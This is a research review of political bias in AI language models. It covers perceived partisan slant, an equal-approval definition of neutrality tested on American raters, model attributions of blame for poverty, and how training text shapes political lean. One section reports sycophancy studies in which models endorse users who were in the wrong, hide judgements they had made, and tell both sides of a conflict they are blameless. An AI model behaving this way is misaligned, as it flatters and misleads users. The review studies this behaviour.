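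Republicans and Democrats agreed to a surprising extent. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both groups perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and they saw one in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven. These counts must include very small slants, because on average the models from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The Democrats' ratings are the more convincing evidence, because distrust of technology companies might lead Republicans to call an answer left-wing but can't explain why Democrats saw a slant towards their own side.

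Readers often noticed what an answer left out. Asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba generated an argument for abolition on the grounds that an execution leaves no second chance. The answer mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and readers perceived it as left-leaning. They detected this extreme form of uneven argument salience without a list of key points.

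*AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) reports a later round of ratings, covering models available by late summer 2025. Raters again judged all the major models except Gemini to lean noticeably left. Democrats saw less of a slant than Republicans did, but still saw a slant in three of the five models. In the first round, OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, followed by those of Elon Musk's company xAI. In the later round, xAI's Grok ranked as the most left-leaning, so a ranking of this kind can go out of date within months.

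### What a request for neutrality changed

When instructed to take a neutral stance, models gave answers that readers found less slanted and of higher quality. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". Harrison's example is a Google model's answer on the death penalty, which gave strong arguments for both positions and noted that the states remain divided. Such an answer differs from a one-sided answer in both arguments and tone, so the ratings don't show whether people were responding to the arguments or the tone. People might see a model as neutral partly because it sounds hesitant.

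Language models were poor substitutes for human readers at judging bias. Grimmer says the models could write more neutrally on request but could not assess bias as the respondents did, and Hall reports that the models' ratings of one another's answers often differed from Americans' ratings. This weakens any claim about perceived slant that relies on a language model as the judge, including claims based on companies' tests of their own products.

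### Maximum equal approval

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that when people disagree about an issue because of their values, an answer should win equal approval from both sides, and as much of it as possible. They ask for high approval as well as equal approval because a model that refused every political question might look unslanted but would be useless.

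Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, first set out this idea in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). He took it from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which an article is neutral if the main participants in a dispute could all agree that it presents their views accurately and as fully as the context permits, even if they still disagree with each other. Stray rejects the simpler idea that a neutral model is one that never changes anyone's mind, because such a model would have to hide good arguments and important facts.

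Suppose that two groups take opposite sides on an issue. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the approval that the answer gets from each group, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would please one group more without pleasing the other less. In symbols, the frontier is

$$\mathcal{P}(x) = \{\, y : \text{there is no } y' \text{ with } s_1(x,y') \ge s_1(x,y) \text{ and } s_2(x,y') \ge s_2(x,y), \text{ at least one of them strictly} \,\}.$$

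The maximum equal approval answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the groups:

$$y_x^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \left| s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y) \right|.$$

Without the frontier, an insulting reply that both groups rated at 0.1 would satisfy the rule, because there would be no gap between their ratings. The reply isn't on the frontier because almost any other reply would please both groups more. If small changes to a text shift approval gradually, and each side likes some answers better than the other side does, the frontier contains exactly one level of equal approval, which is the highest the two groups can reach together. Nobody can test every possible answer, so researchers look for the best one among those they have collected.

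The formula doesn't include the sizes of the groups, so on an issue that splits 70 to 30, the minority's approval counts as much as the majority's. This makes the standard more like the balanced answer than the representative model. Stray and colleagues note that one could instead aim for approval in proportion to each side's numbers.

### How the researchers tested it

Stray and colleagues recruited 7,434 Americans and released their ratings as a dataset called PARETO. For each of 20 issues, the researchers chose one policy question that closely follows earlier polls, such as whether abortion should be legal in all or most cases. A participant's answer determined their side on that issue, regardless of the party they supported. This was sensible because most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions. Views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related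 to the main left–right divide.

The researchers took the prompts from Reddit, an online forum, and edited them lightly. Each issue has ten prompts, two at each of five levels from "strongly for" to "strongly against". For example, "What are your opinions on gun control?" is neutral, and "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" is against affirmative action.

Each of the 200 prompts received eight answers, making 1,600 in total. Five were default responses of about 150 words, one each from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, which were two one-sided answers and a balanced one. For the balanced answer, the researchers had the model condense the two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length and add a short opening and a closing that took no side. The "for" paragraph came first for half of the prompts.

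Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair", which gave 208,152 ratings in total. The researchers converted the ratings to numbers, with 0 for "strongly disagree", 0.5 for "neither agree nor disagree", 0.75 for "agree" and 1 for "strongly agree". An approval score of 0.68 is therefore an average rating slightly below "agree", not the share of people who approved.

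### What the two sides approved of

The table gives the average approval for each type of answer from the more conservative side and the more liberal side across the 20 issues. It also shows how often each type was on the Pareto frontier and how often it was the best equal-approval answer of the eight.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier (% of issues) | Best equal approval (% of issues) |
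|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85 | 60 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65 | 10 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35 | 15 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75 | 15 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50 | 0 |
| Conservative side only (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85 | 0 |
| Liberal side only (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70 | 0 |

Stray and colleagues applied the definition to each issue separately, but the averages across issues illustrate how it works. GPT's default answer has an approval gap of 0.12 in favour of liberals. Switching to the balanced answer would raise conservative approval by 0.08 and lower liberal approval by 0.03. Neither answer is better for both groups, so both are on the frontier, and the balanced one fits the definition better because its gap is only 0.01.

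Grok's gap is also 0.01, but its default answer isn't on the frontier, because the balanced answer scores 0.08 higher with each side. The gap is small partly because differences on individual issues cancel out in the average. Grok's answers were more popular with the liberal side on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, and with the conservative side on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy.

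The size of this effect follows from another figure that Stray and colleagues report, the average approval from whichever side liked an answer less. For any issue, the gap equals the sum of the two scores minus twice the lower one. Grok's lower score averages 0.56, so its typical gap on a single issue is about

$$0.60 + 0.61 - 2 \times 0.56 = 0.09.$$

The same calculation gives 0.03 for the balanced answer and 0.12 for GPT's default. GPT's typical gap is as large as its overall lean, so its answers must have favoured the liberal side on nearly every issue. Grok's answers favoured different sides on different issues, so they were even on average, but one side usually preferred the answer on any given issue.

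People most liked one-sided answers that agreed with them. Each side's approval was 0.06 lower for the balanced answer than for its own side's case. Stray and colleagues consider this a small drop and think a balanced model could keep its partisan users. Participants' willingness to use the AI again rose and fell with their approval. But they rated one answer at a time and never had to choose between a balanced model and one that took their side, so the study doesn't show which they would go back to.

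In the PARETO ratings, both sides preferred answers that echoed their politics, which seems to conflict with one of Hall's results. He reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers scored as unslanted, and concludes that Americans don't want models that echo their politics. The results may differ because people often fail to notice a slant they agree with. Hall relied on readers to judge which answers were slanted, whereas Stray and colleagues made answers one-sided on purpose.

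The fairness ratings support this explanation. Participants rated a text that argued only their own side's case as at least as fair as one that presented both sides. Agreement with "This AI response is fair" fell by up to 2 per cent when they got the balanced answer. The researchers also had a model classify participants' comments, and about 14 per cent of the comments on well-liked one-sided answers praised their balance. Fairness ratings from one side are therefore of little use without ratings from the other.

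### Where agreement was harder to reach

On all 20 issues, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best types reached 0.70 with both sides on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. Most of the default answers on these two issues were more popular with the conservative side, contrary to the general pattern. Abortion and healthcare were among the most difficult issues.

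Conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent on abortion when they read the balanced answer instead of the case for their own side. The largest drop that Stray and colleagues mention for liberals is 14 per cent, on moving money from the police to social services. They argue that people disapproved of seeing the other side included at all, and that the balanced answers can't have been at fault because they always contained a paragraph for each side.

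Some participants felt that way. One wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". But equal paragraphs can still contain unequal arguments, and Stray and colleagues say elsewhere that a side might approve less if the model picked weaker arguments for it. This could explain some of the loss in conservatives' approval on abortion. Researchers could test this by asking committed opponents of abortion to write their side's paragraph and seeing whether approval recovers.

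Answers to questions with charged wording also got significantly lower approval than answers to neutrally worded ones, especially when the models were responding by default. Tests that use only neutral questions may therefore make models look more acceptable than they are in ordinary use.

The results for single issues are less certain than the overall averages. About 186 people rated each type of answer on each issue, or 93 per side. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error for one side's average would be about 0.06, as large as many of the differences between answers. A repeat of the study could easily produce a different winner on several issues. The balanced answer would probably still be ahead because its lead is wide, and it was also the best on 60 per cent of issues under two other measures of the gap.

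### Can approval stand in for neutrality?

One objection to judging answers by approval is that people can approve of something false. Stray and colleagues reply that they chose questions about values. They add that facts and values are hard to separate in real controversies, because people also disagree about which sources to trust. They expect the standard to favour accuracy, because an answer that misleads in one side's favour will lose the other side's approval. They leave testing this to future work, and nobody in the study checked whether the 1,600 answers were correct.

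The hypothesis is plausible where one side knows enough to spot an error. It doesn't hold when both sides believe the same mistake, or when neither can detect it in a 150-word text. Hall's method also depends on perceptions, but Hall accepts that readers may see a correct answer as slanted, and thinks some matters of fact or principle should outweigh their reactions.

#### A format that the researchers imposed

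Stray and colleagues note that the balanced answer was not any model's default response, and describe it as a way to measure how much approval is achievable. A developer could adopt the same procedure, but an ordinary user of GPT-5.4 would get something closer to the default answer, which had a gap of 0.12.

Even for the default answers, the researchers asked for 150 words with light formatting and turned off the models' reasoning, the extra text that some models produce before they reply. Such details can affect results a great deal. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* describes a rerun of the Washington Post's test on GPT-5.5. With the Post's own instructions, the results were similar to the original, in which 80 per cent of the answers gave only left-leaning arguments. Without the 30-word limit, the share was 62 per cent. Without any of the instructions, which also included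 writing at a ninth-grade level, it was 34 per cent. This partly explains why GPT looked so one-sided in the Post's test and so neutral in the Swedish study. PARETO's default scores also describe short answers, and GPT might do better or worse if it could write longer ones.

#### American participants who read other people's questions

All the participants were Americans on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. The researchers aimed for 45 per cent conservatives, 15 per cent moderates and 40 per cent liberals, and had to raise the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to find enough conservatives. Most participants were women, and the average age was 40. Because the analysis compares the two sides of each issue, the people on each side need to be typical of that side, even if the whole sample doesn't match the population. Conservatives who take online surveys about AI may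 be more open to it than other conservatives.

Stray and colleagues argue that their definition should work in other countries because it requires only people's positions and their approval, not a left–right scale. They have not yet tried it outside the United States.

Participants also read replies to questions that somebody else had asked. A person who angrily asks why affirmative action isn't racist may judge the reply more harshly than a stranger would. Real chatbots can also tailor their answers to the user. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a report from a Princeton research centre, notes that ChatGPT may remember where a user works and take it into account when asked for voting advice. If two people who disagree receive different answers, each may approve of their own, but this wouldn't show that both accept the same answer.

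#### People who reject the other side

Stray defends including the opposing view, even though some people object to any mention of it. He expects that on a question as bitterly disputed as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, the best possible answer might win the approval of only 20 per cent of each side. One reason is the hostile media effect, the well-documented tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. He still considers such an answer the right default, because people who hold opposing views have equal dignity even if their views are not equally good.

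Critics could object that this gives terrible ideas an audience. Stray and colleagues answer that an idea with enough supporters to cause a public controversy already has an audience, and that factions shut out of democratic debate are likely to attack democracy. They make an exception for extreme cases such as incitement to imminent violence.

Treating two sides equally can also preserve an imbalance of power between them. Stray and colleagues reply that less powerful groups are often minorities, and that weighting each side's approval equally gives a minority more influence than its numbers would. This helps a small, marginalised group, but it also gives extra influence to a small group that is already powerful, such as the owners of an industry that the public wants to tax. Stray and colleagues accept that some situations may call for giving one side's approval more weight, and leave this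 to later research.

Measuring equal approval requires deciding which groups count as sides. For the 20 issues in PARETO, the researchers chose two positions each. For wider use, they suggest a clustering method that divides the public into *k* positions and guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. The choice of *k* therefore affects which groups are guaranteed representation. On an issue that splits 70 to 30, the minority has no guarantee if *k* is 2, where the threshold is 50%, but has one if *k* is 4, where the threshold is 25%.

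## Do models place responsibility on individuals?

The invented answer about homelessness ended with what the homeless person has to do, and observers often say that real answers do the same. Few researchers have tested this directly. The phrase "individual accountability" also covers at least three things, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

### Three meanings of individual accountability

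Suppose a man has lost his flat. A text might say that he lost it because he gambled away the rent, which explains the outcome by his own choices. It might say that how he spends his money is nobody else's business, which defends his freedom to choose. Or it might say that his landlord should face consequences for illegally changing the locks, which holds a wrongdoer accountable. All three focus on an individual, but a reader could easily accept one and reject the others.

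Attributing outcomes to personal choices is mostly a right-wing view in the United States. According to Pew Research Center's *Why people are rich and poor*, Republicans attribute both wealth and poverty to people's own efforts, while Democrats are more likely to cite circumstances and advantages. Defending freedom to choose is a libertarian position, which can favour the left on abortion and the right on guns. Both sides support holding wrongdoers accountable, although the left may be thinking of a polluting company and the right of a shoplifter.

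Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found a libertarian tilt in models' arguments, but it concerns freedom to choose, so it doesn't show that models blame poor people for being poor. If anything, the left-wing tilt on economic topics makes such blame less likely.

### Individual and structural explanations of poverty

Poverty can have both individual causes, such as overspending, and structural ones, such as low wages. For example, a worker may lose her job because a recession closed her factory, and still be unemployed two years later because she decided not to retrain. Which causes people emphasize affects what they think should be done about poverty. *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (2025) treats contempt for poor people as an obstacle to reducing poverty, and links it to the belief that they are to blame for their situation and don't deserve help.

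Whether people hold society or the individual responsible for a problem depends partly on how the news presents it. Research on American television news, published in 1990, found that viewers held society responsible for poverty when a report presented it as a general outcome, but held the individual responsible when the report was about one particular poor person. Similarly, in the 1986 General Social Survey, the amount of public assistance people thought right for a poor family varied with the description of the family.

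Tests of language models may have the same problem. A prompt about one employee who keeps arriving late invites an explanation about that employee, whereas a prompt about the national poverty rate invites one about the economy. Experiments that use only prompts about individuals could therefore make models look more individualist than they are when writing about policy.

### How models explain success and failure

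Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, tested how models explain a person's success or failure, such as winning a maths competition or failing a programming class. They combined 400 templates from ten areas of life with names that suggested a gender, nationality, race or religion to produce about 140,000 prompts. The model had to choose between four explanations from attribution theory, the psychological study of how people assign causes: effort, ability, task difficulty and luck.

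Effort and ability are internal causes, and difficulty and luck are external ones. The score for each prompt is the difference between the two kinds:

$$d = (p_{\text{effort}} + p_{\text{ability}}) - (p_{\text{difficulty}} + p_{\text{luck}}),$$

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to an explanation. If a model explains a failure with probabilities of 0.50 for low effort, 0.10 for low ability, 0.15 for difficulty and 0.25 for bad luck, then *d* is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

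Swapping the figures for effort and ability would leave the score at 0.20, but the model would then attribute the failure mostly to a lack of talent, which nobody chooses. A positive score therefore does not necessarily mean that the model holds the individual accountable. A negative score reflects attribution to a hard exam or bad luck, which have little to do with institutions, economic conditions or discrimination, so it does not amount to a structural explanation.

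When a prompt mentioned only one person, the models tended to explain success by internal causes and failure by external ones, which is close to the opposite of blaming people for their misfortunes. However, the three main models differed. Aya Expanse 8B, the smallest, favoured difficulty and luck as explanations for both success and failure. The larger Qwen and Llama models relied most on effort, though Qwen also often explained failure by bad luck. In education, technology and the environment, both frequently attributed failure to low effort as well as to difficulty, which is closer to blaming individuals, as critics describe.

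Raj and colleagues also tried prompts in which two people had the same outcome. When both people failed, all three models gave more internal explanations than when one person failed alone. This is odd, because a second person's failure is some evidence that the task was hard. It suggests that the way a prompt presents a failure can affect how much a model blames the person, regardless of the facts.

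The researchers conclude that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure, but some of the detailed results do not fit this pattern. For example, the models gave more internal explanations for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men from the same groups, and they often attributed the failures of French and German people to internal causes.

*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, in which GPT-4o and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5 read about an employee who was consistently late and rated ten possible reasons. The researchers ran the task 100 times for each model in English and in Chinese. English prompts led to higher ratings for individual causes and lower ratings for collective causes than Chinese prompts did. Psychologists have found a similar difference between North Americans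 and East Asians. The language of the question can therefore affect how much a model blames the employee.

#### Advice to one person

The impression that models stress personal responsibility may come partly from the advice they give. In interviews for *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026), people who work in peer support, where staff draw on their own experience of mental illness, said that models overlooked obstacles such as unaffordable services, discrimination and unsafe families. One described recommendations for services in another town that no bus went to.

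Advice about what a user should do assigns a duty to the individual without necessarily explaining what caused the problem. Someone who asks how to get treatment needs steps they can take themselves, and an essay on health funding would not help them much. A researcher who counted every sentence about what the user should do as evidence of an individual explanation would therefore find individualism in almost any useful reply.

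### Individualism on questionnaires

Other researchers have asked models about their general outlook. Li, Li and Wan (2025), in *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models*, gave 28 models 640 statements to rate from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The statements form four scales of 160 each. These are the average scores of the nine models that the researchers discuss in most detail:

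| Scale | Some of what it covers | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarianism | Fair distribution, social justice, collective responsibility | 4.22–4.56 |
| Individualism | Self-responsibility, freedom of choice, competition | 3.90–4.21 |
| Hierarchy | Obedience, order, dependence on rules | 3.44–3.69 |
| Fatalism | Helplessness, belief in fate, acceptance of inequality | 2.57–3.09 |

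The models endorsed individualism, but all nine endorsed egalitarianism more. The individualism scale combines two of the three meanings, crediting success to personal effort and resisting institutional constraints, so a model could score high mainly by defending people's freedom to make their own decisions.

Agreement with such statements may not mean much. The same models strongly endorsed equality but also mildly endorsed hierarchy, so a general tendency to agree could account for part of every score. Some scores were also easy to change. Gemma 3 27B's individualism score fell from 4.06 to 2.98 when the prompt said that none of five other participants had agreed with its previous answer, although Llama 3.3 70B's score hardly changed. GPT-4o wrote the statements for this study, so no existing poll shows how the public would answer them.

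Tang, Zeng and Dong, in *Unveiling Cultural Cognition in AI*, gave 11 models an established psychological questionnaire with 32 statements. It measures individualism and collectivism separately, so a respondent can score highly on both. Scores are out of 100, with 60 as the neutral point. Eight models scored higher on individualism than on collectivism, including GPT-4o, with 75.0 for individualism and 66.2 for collectivism. GPT-4o mini leaned strongly towards collectivism, with 67.5 for individualism and 85.0 for collectivism. The individualism statements include "I am a unique individual" and "Competition is the law of nature", and a person could agree with both while believing that poverty is mostly due to low wages.

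A model might also get such questions wrong because it confuses the concepts. Shan, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Collectivism and individualism political bias in large language models*, therefore first asked models for value judgements and looked for political bias in the answers, then refined the questions to check whether the models knew the difference between collectivism and individualism. Some models distinguished the two well but still gave answers that were not neutral, while others did badly at both steps. Bias in the models that understood the concepts is more informative, because confusion can't explain it. Shan and colleagues report that the degree of bias varied between models, which doesn't show that the models share a lean towards individualism.

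A model's country of origin may affect how much it values freedom to choose. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, found that Western models prioritised values such as "Autonomy", while Chinese models prioritised values such as "Harmony". Across eight tasks, however, Hu and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's country of origin and the culture its answers resembled.

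Questionnaire answers can also be a poor guide to what a model does. GPT-4o had an egalitarianism score of 4.53 in Li and colleagues' study. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tasks in which people and models divided resources. In one task, the most common human answer (32.6 per cent of responses) was the allocation that left everyone equally well off. GPT-4o gave that answer once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. They tended to favour economic efficiency. These findings are not about blame, but they are a good reason to study what models write about poverty instead of relying on the values they endorse.

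### Which values models add to an argument

One study, *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics* (Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha, 2026), does examine written arguments. It involved 465 people from India and the United States. Some of them wrote comments on online threads about same-sex marriage or Islam, and GPT-4 rewrote the comments to be more constructive, which gave 336 pairs. GPT-4 then labelled the values in each part of a comment according to a widely used psychological theory of ten basic values, and two of the researchers checked and corrected all the labels.

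Five of the ten values changed significantly. The table shows what share of the labelled parts expressed each one:

| Value | Concern | Original (%) | Rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Equality and social justice | 29.6 | 42.7 |
| Benevolence | The welfare of others | 12.1 | 21.2 |
| Security | Social order and stability | 18.2 | 10.6 |
| Tradition | One's culture or religion | 10.0 | 5.0 |
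| Conformity | Following rules | 6.3 | 2.4 |

Because the shares add up to 100 per cent, part of the decline in the last three rows is automatic. Universalism and benevolence together rose from about 42 to 64 per cent, so the other values had to shrink by 38 per cent on average. Security fell by about 42 per cent, only slightly more than the average. Tradition fell by half and conformity by more than 60 per cent, so GPT-4 seems to have reduced these two in particular.

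Shahid and colleagues found that GPT-4 shifted the arguments towards concern for other people, which one would not expect from a model that stresses individual accountability. They found no significant change in self-direction (independence in thought and action) or achievement, the values closest to individualism.

The rewriting often changed the writer's position as well. The prompt specified whether the writer supported or opposed same-sex marriage or Islam, but when GPT-4 changed the values in an opponent's comment, it also made the stance more neutral or supportive in 91 per cent of cases. Other participants then read both versions of comments written only by people who shared their stance, and chose the version that better fitted their own values. Americans who opposed same-sex marriage chose the original 56.9 per cent of the time, while those who supported it chose the rewritten version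 68.4 per cent of the time.

These results come from an older model and a request for respectful and balanced comments, so they don't describe default responses. An instruction to be respectful may itself favour benevolence. Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023), in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, found little explicit bias when they asked ChatGPT to elaborate on statements that each expressed a particular value. The text mostly kept to the value in the prompt. Models may write readily about any value on request but favour some values when they have to decide what makes a comment constructive. Arguments about marriage and religion also give a writer little reason to discuss who is responsible for poverty.

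### Do models hold wrongdoers answerable?

Models often place too little responsibility on users who may have done wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but models still endorsed their actions too often. On general requests for personal advice, models endorsed users' actions 47 per cent more often than human advisers did, on average. In experiments, this flattery made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

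Models may judge a person more harshly when they aren't talking to that person. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which first judged a user's action independently and then replied to the user directly. Models that had judged the action wrong often left this out of the reply, and the difference between the two sets of judgements was statistically significant for all seven. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes an extreme form called moral sycophancy, in which a model tells each side of the same conflict that they are not at fault.

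The human verdicts in this research come largely from Reddit and probably reflect American norms. The research also concerns how models treat their users, and models might be stricter with a burglar or a negligent company outside the conversation. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) presents test cases in two languages for judgements of responsibility, blame and credit. It describes the subject as underexplored and says it is unclear how closely models' judgements resemble people's.

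### What the public thinks about poverty and homelessness

A model that mentions personal choices when explaining homelessness is in line with American public opinion. UChicago Harris (2025) and the AP-NORC Center surveyed 1,121 adults in August 2025. Of these, 63 per cent called personal choices a major factor in homelessness, 63 per cent named job loss, and 64 per cent named a lack of affordable housing. More named substance abuse (76 per cent) and mental health problems (75 per cent). The margin of error was 4 percentage points, so personal choices, job loss and housing were effectively tied.

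The parties disagreed much more about some causes than these totals suggest:

| Major factor | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices, in poverty | 77 | 49 |
| Personal choices, in homelessness | 77 | 51 |
| Lack of government support, in poverty | 21 | 61 |
| Lack of government support, in homelessness | 26 | 63 |

Among adults, 76 per cent thought that the federal government had at least a moderate responsibility to address poverty, and 78 per cent said this of state and local governments. The federal figure was 80 per cent among Democrats and 72 per cent among Republicans (AP-NORC, 2025). Many people must therefore believe both that personal choices keep people poor and that government should do something about it. The invented answer about homelessness differs from this view mainly because it gives the government no clear role, and less because it mentions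 personal choices.

The wording of a poll can also make the public look more or less individualist. In the 2025 poll, people could call any number of factors major. In an older survey, the subject of Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Point to Circumstances, Not Work Ethic*, respondents had to choose between explanations. Courthouse News reports that 71 per cent said a poor person had faced more obstacles than most other people, and 26 per cent said the person had not worked as hard. Both results can be true, because somebody can consider choices a major factor and obstacles a bigger one. A researcher could reach different conclusions about a model depending on which poll they compared it with.

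### The missing comparison

No study appears to have compared what models write about poverty or homelessness with polls like these, so it is unknown whether models place more or less responsibility on individuals than the public does.

Researchers could test this by giving current models open-ended questions, such as "Why do people become homeless?", and realistic writing tasks, then collecting several hundred answers to each. Human coders would mark every cause in the text and count the words devoted to it. They would separately mark who should act according to the text, because the poll shows that people can blame individuals and still expect government to help. They would have to decide beforehand how to classify addiction, the cause the public names most often, since a text can present it as a choice or as an illness.

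Comparing the results directly with the poll would be misleading. A model that listed the same five causes in every answer would mention each of them 100 per cent of the time, and so would seem to stress both personal choices and housing more than the public does. It would be better to have a representative sample of people write answers to the same questions, and have the coders label the answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. If people devoted 30 per cent of their words about causes to personal choices, a figure of 45 per cent for a model would directly support the claim that it stresses individual accountability, while 15 per cent would count against it.

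Half of the prompts should ask about homelessness in general and half about one named person who has lost their home. If the models blamed individuals only in answers about the named person, their answers would follow roughly the same pattern as television viewers' responses in the 1980s.

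## Which parts of training produce these habits?

A model's political lean, or its habit of listing several views, could come from the text it learned to predict, from the people or models that rated its answers, or from rules that its developer wrote. Tests of the finished model can't show which. To find out, researchers have to change one of these and keep everything else the same. Outsiders can't do this with ChatGPT or Claude, whose developers keep most details of their training secret, so they experiment on smaller open models or look for patterns across finished ones. The experiments show cause and effect only in the models that the researchers trained, while the patterns cover more models but usually have other possible explanations.

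### The politics of the training text

A few developers publish their training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from six collections used to train three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Collection | Stage of training | Left (%) | Right (%) | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
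|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pretraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Example replies (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| Preferred and rejected replies (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

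Only about one pretraining document in 20 took a political side. The post-training collections contained less political text, but that text was more lopsided. When tested on news articles that people had already labelled, the labelling method missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance toward the left may be larger.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' answers in eight policy areas, such as migration and social welfare. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the stance of the data is

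$$\frac{S - O}{S + O},$$

so 60 supporting and 40 opposing documents give a stance of 0.20. To find the models' stances, the researchers put 239 statements from European voting advice applications to them, 2,160 times each in varied wordings. The average correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data was 0.88.

Each of these correlations is based on only eight policy areas. The four pretraining collections also resembled one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, although the researchers deliberately picked models whose data did not overlap. Falcon's answers would therefore probably have matched Pythia's data almost as well as Falcon's. We would expect this result if models absorb the politics of English-language web text, but Ceron and colleagues stress that it is an association, so it doesn't show that changing the data would change the model.

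### Experiments that change the text

An older experiment did show that training text can shift a model's political leaning. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, each time on one of six text collections. Each collection contained left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news outlets or Reddit. The collections were similar in size and each model started from the same point, so the runs differed mainly in the content of the text.

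Left-wing text generally moved the models towards the libertarian left of the Political Compass Test, and right-wing text moved them the other way. In the most noticeable case, posts from left-wing parts of Reddit changed RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, on a scale from −10 (most libertarian) to 10 (most authoritarian). Most shifts were much smaller. News articles changed RoBERTa's social score by 0.64 on average, and social media posts by 1.60. Feng and colleagues concluded that the leaning a model gets from its original pretraining is hard to change, perhaps because the original data is so much larger than the data added later.

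RoBERTa and GPT-2 are tiny by current standards, and neither is a chatbot. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. In simulated debates, Qwen and Llama models accepted arguments from left-leaning debaters more often than from right-leaning ones. The gap was 13.6 percentage points even when the debaters defended the same position for different reasons. The researchers then trained copies of two versions of Qwen3, an open Chinese model, on the same set of 52,304 political articles, taken from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok.

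After training on Wikipedia, the smaller Qwen3 still accepted arguments from left-leaning debaters 13.1 points more often than those from right-leaning ones. After training on Grokipedia, the gap was 1.2 points in favour of the right. In the larger version, the gap was 8.6 points after Wikipedia and 0.1 after Grokipedia. Only the text differed, so this is good evidence that a model's political lean can depend on its training text. But the researchers added the articles to existing models, where text may have more influence than it would in a vast pretraining collection. They also measured how models responded to other people's arguments, not what models write by default.

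### How a language can stand in for a public

A model's politics can vary with the language of the prompt, even if nobody selects partisan training text, because the language affects which training text is relevant. Walker and Timoneda (2025), in *Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?*, compared GPT's answers in languages whose speakers tend to have different political attitudes. According to Notes from Poland, they had GPT-3.5 respond to phrases such as "A woman who has an abortion is", and it was 23 per cent more likely to give a liberal response in Swedish than in Polish. Swedish responses more often said she was in control of her body, while Polish ones more often called her a murderer or a criminal. English responses fell in between.

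This order matches public opinion. Among ten European countries in a Pew survey, Poland had the largest share of people who thought abortion should be illegal (36 per cent) and Sweden the smallest (4 per cent). GPT-4's responses on economic issues were also more conservative in Polish than in Swedish. GPT-3.5 produced texts with negative views of Catalan independence twice as often in Spanish as in Catalan.

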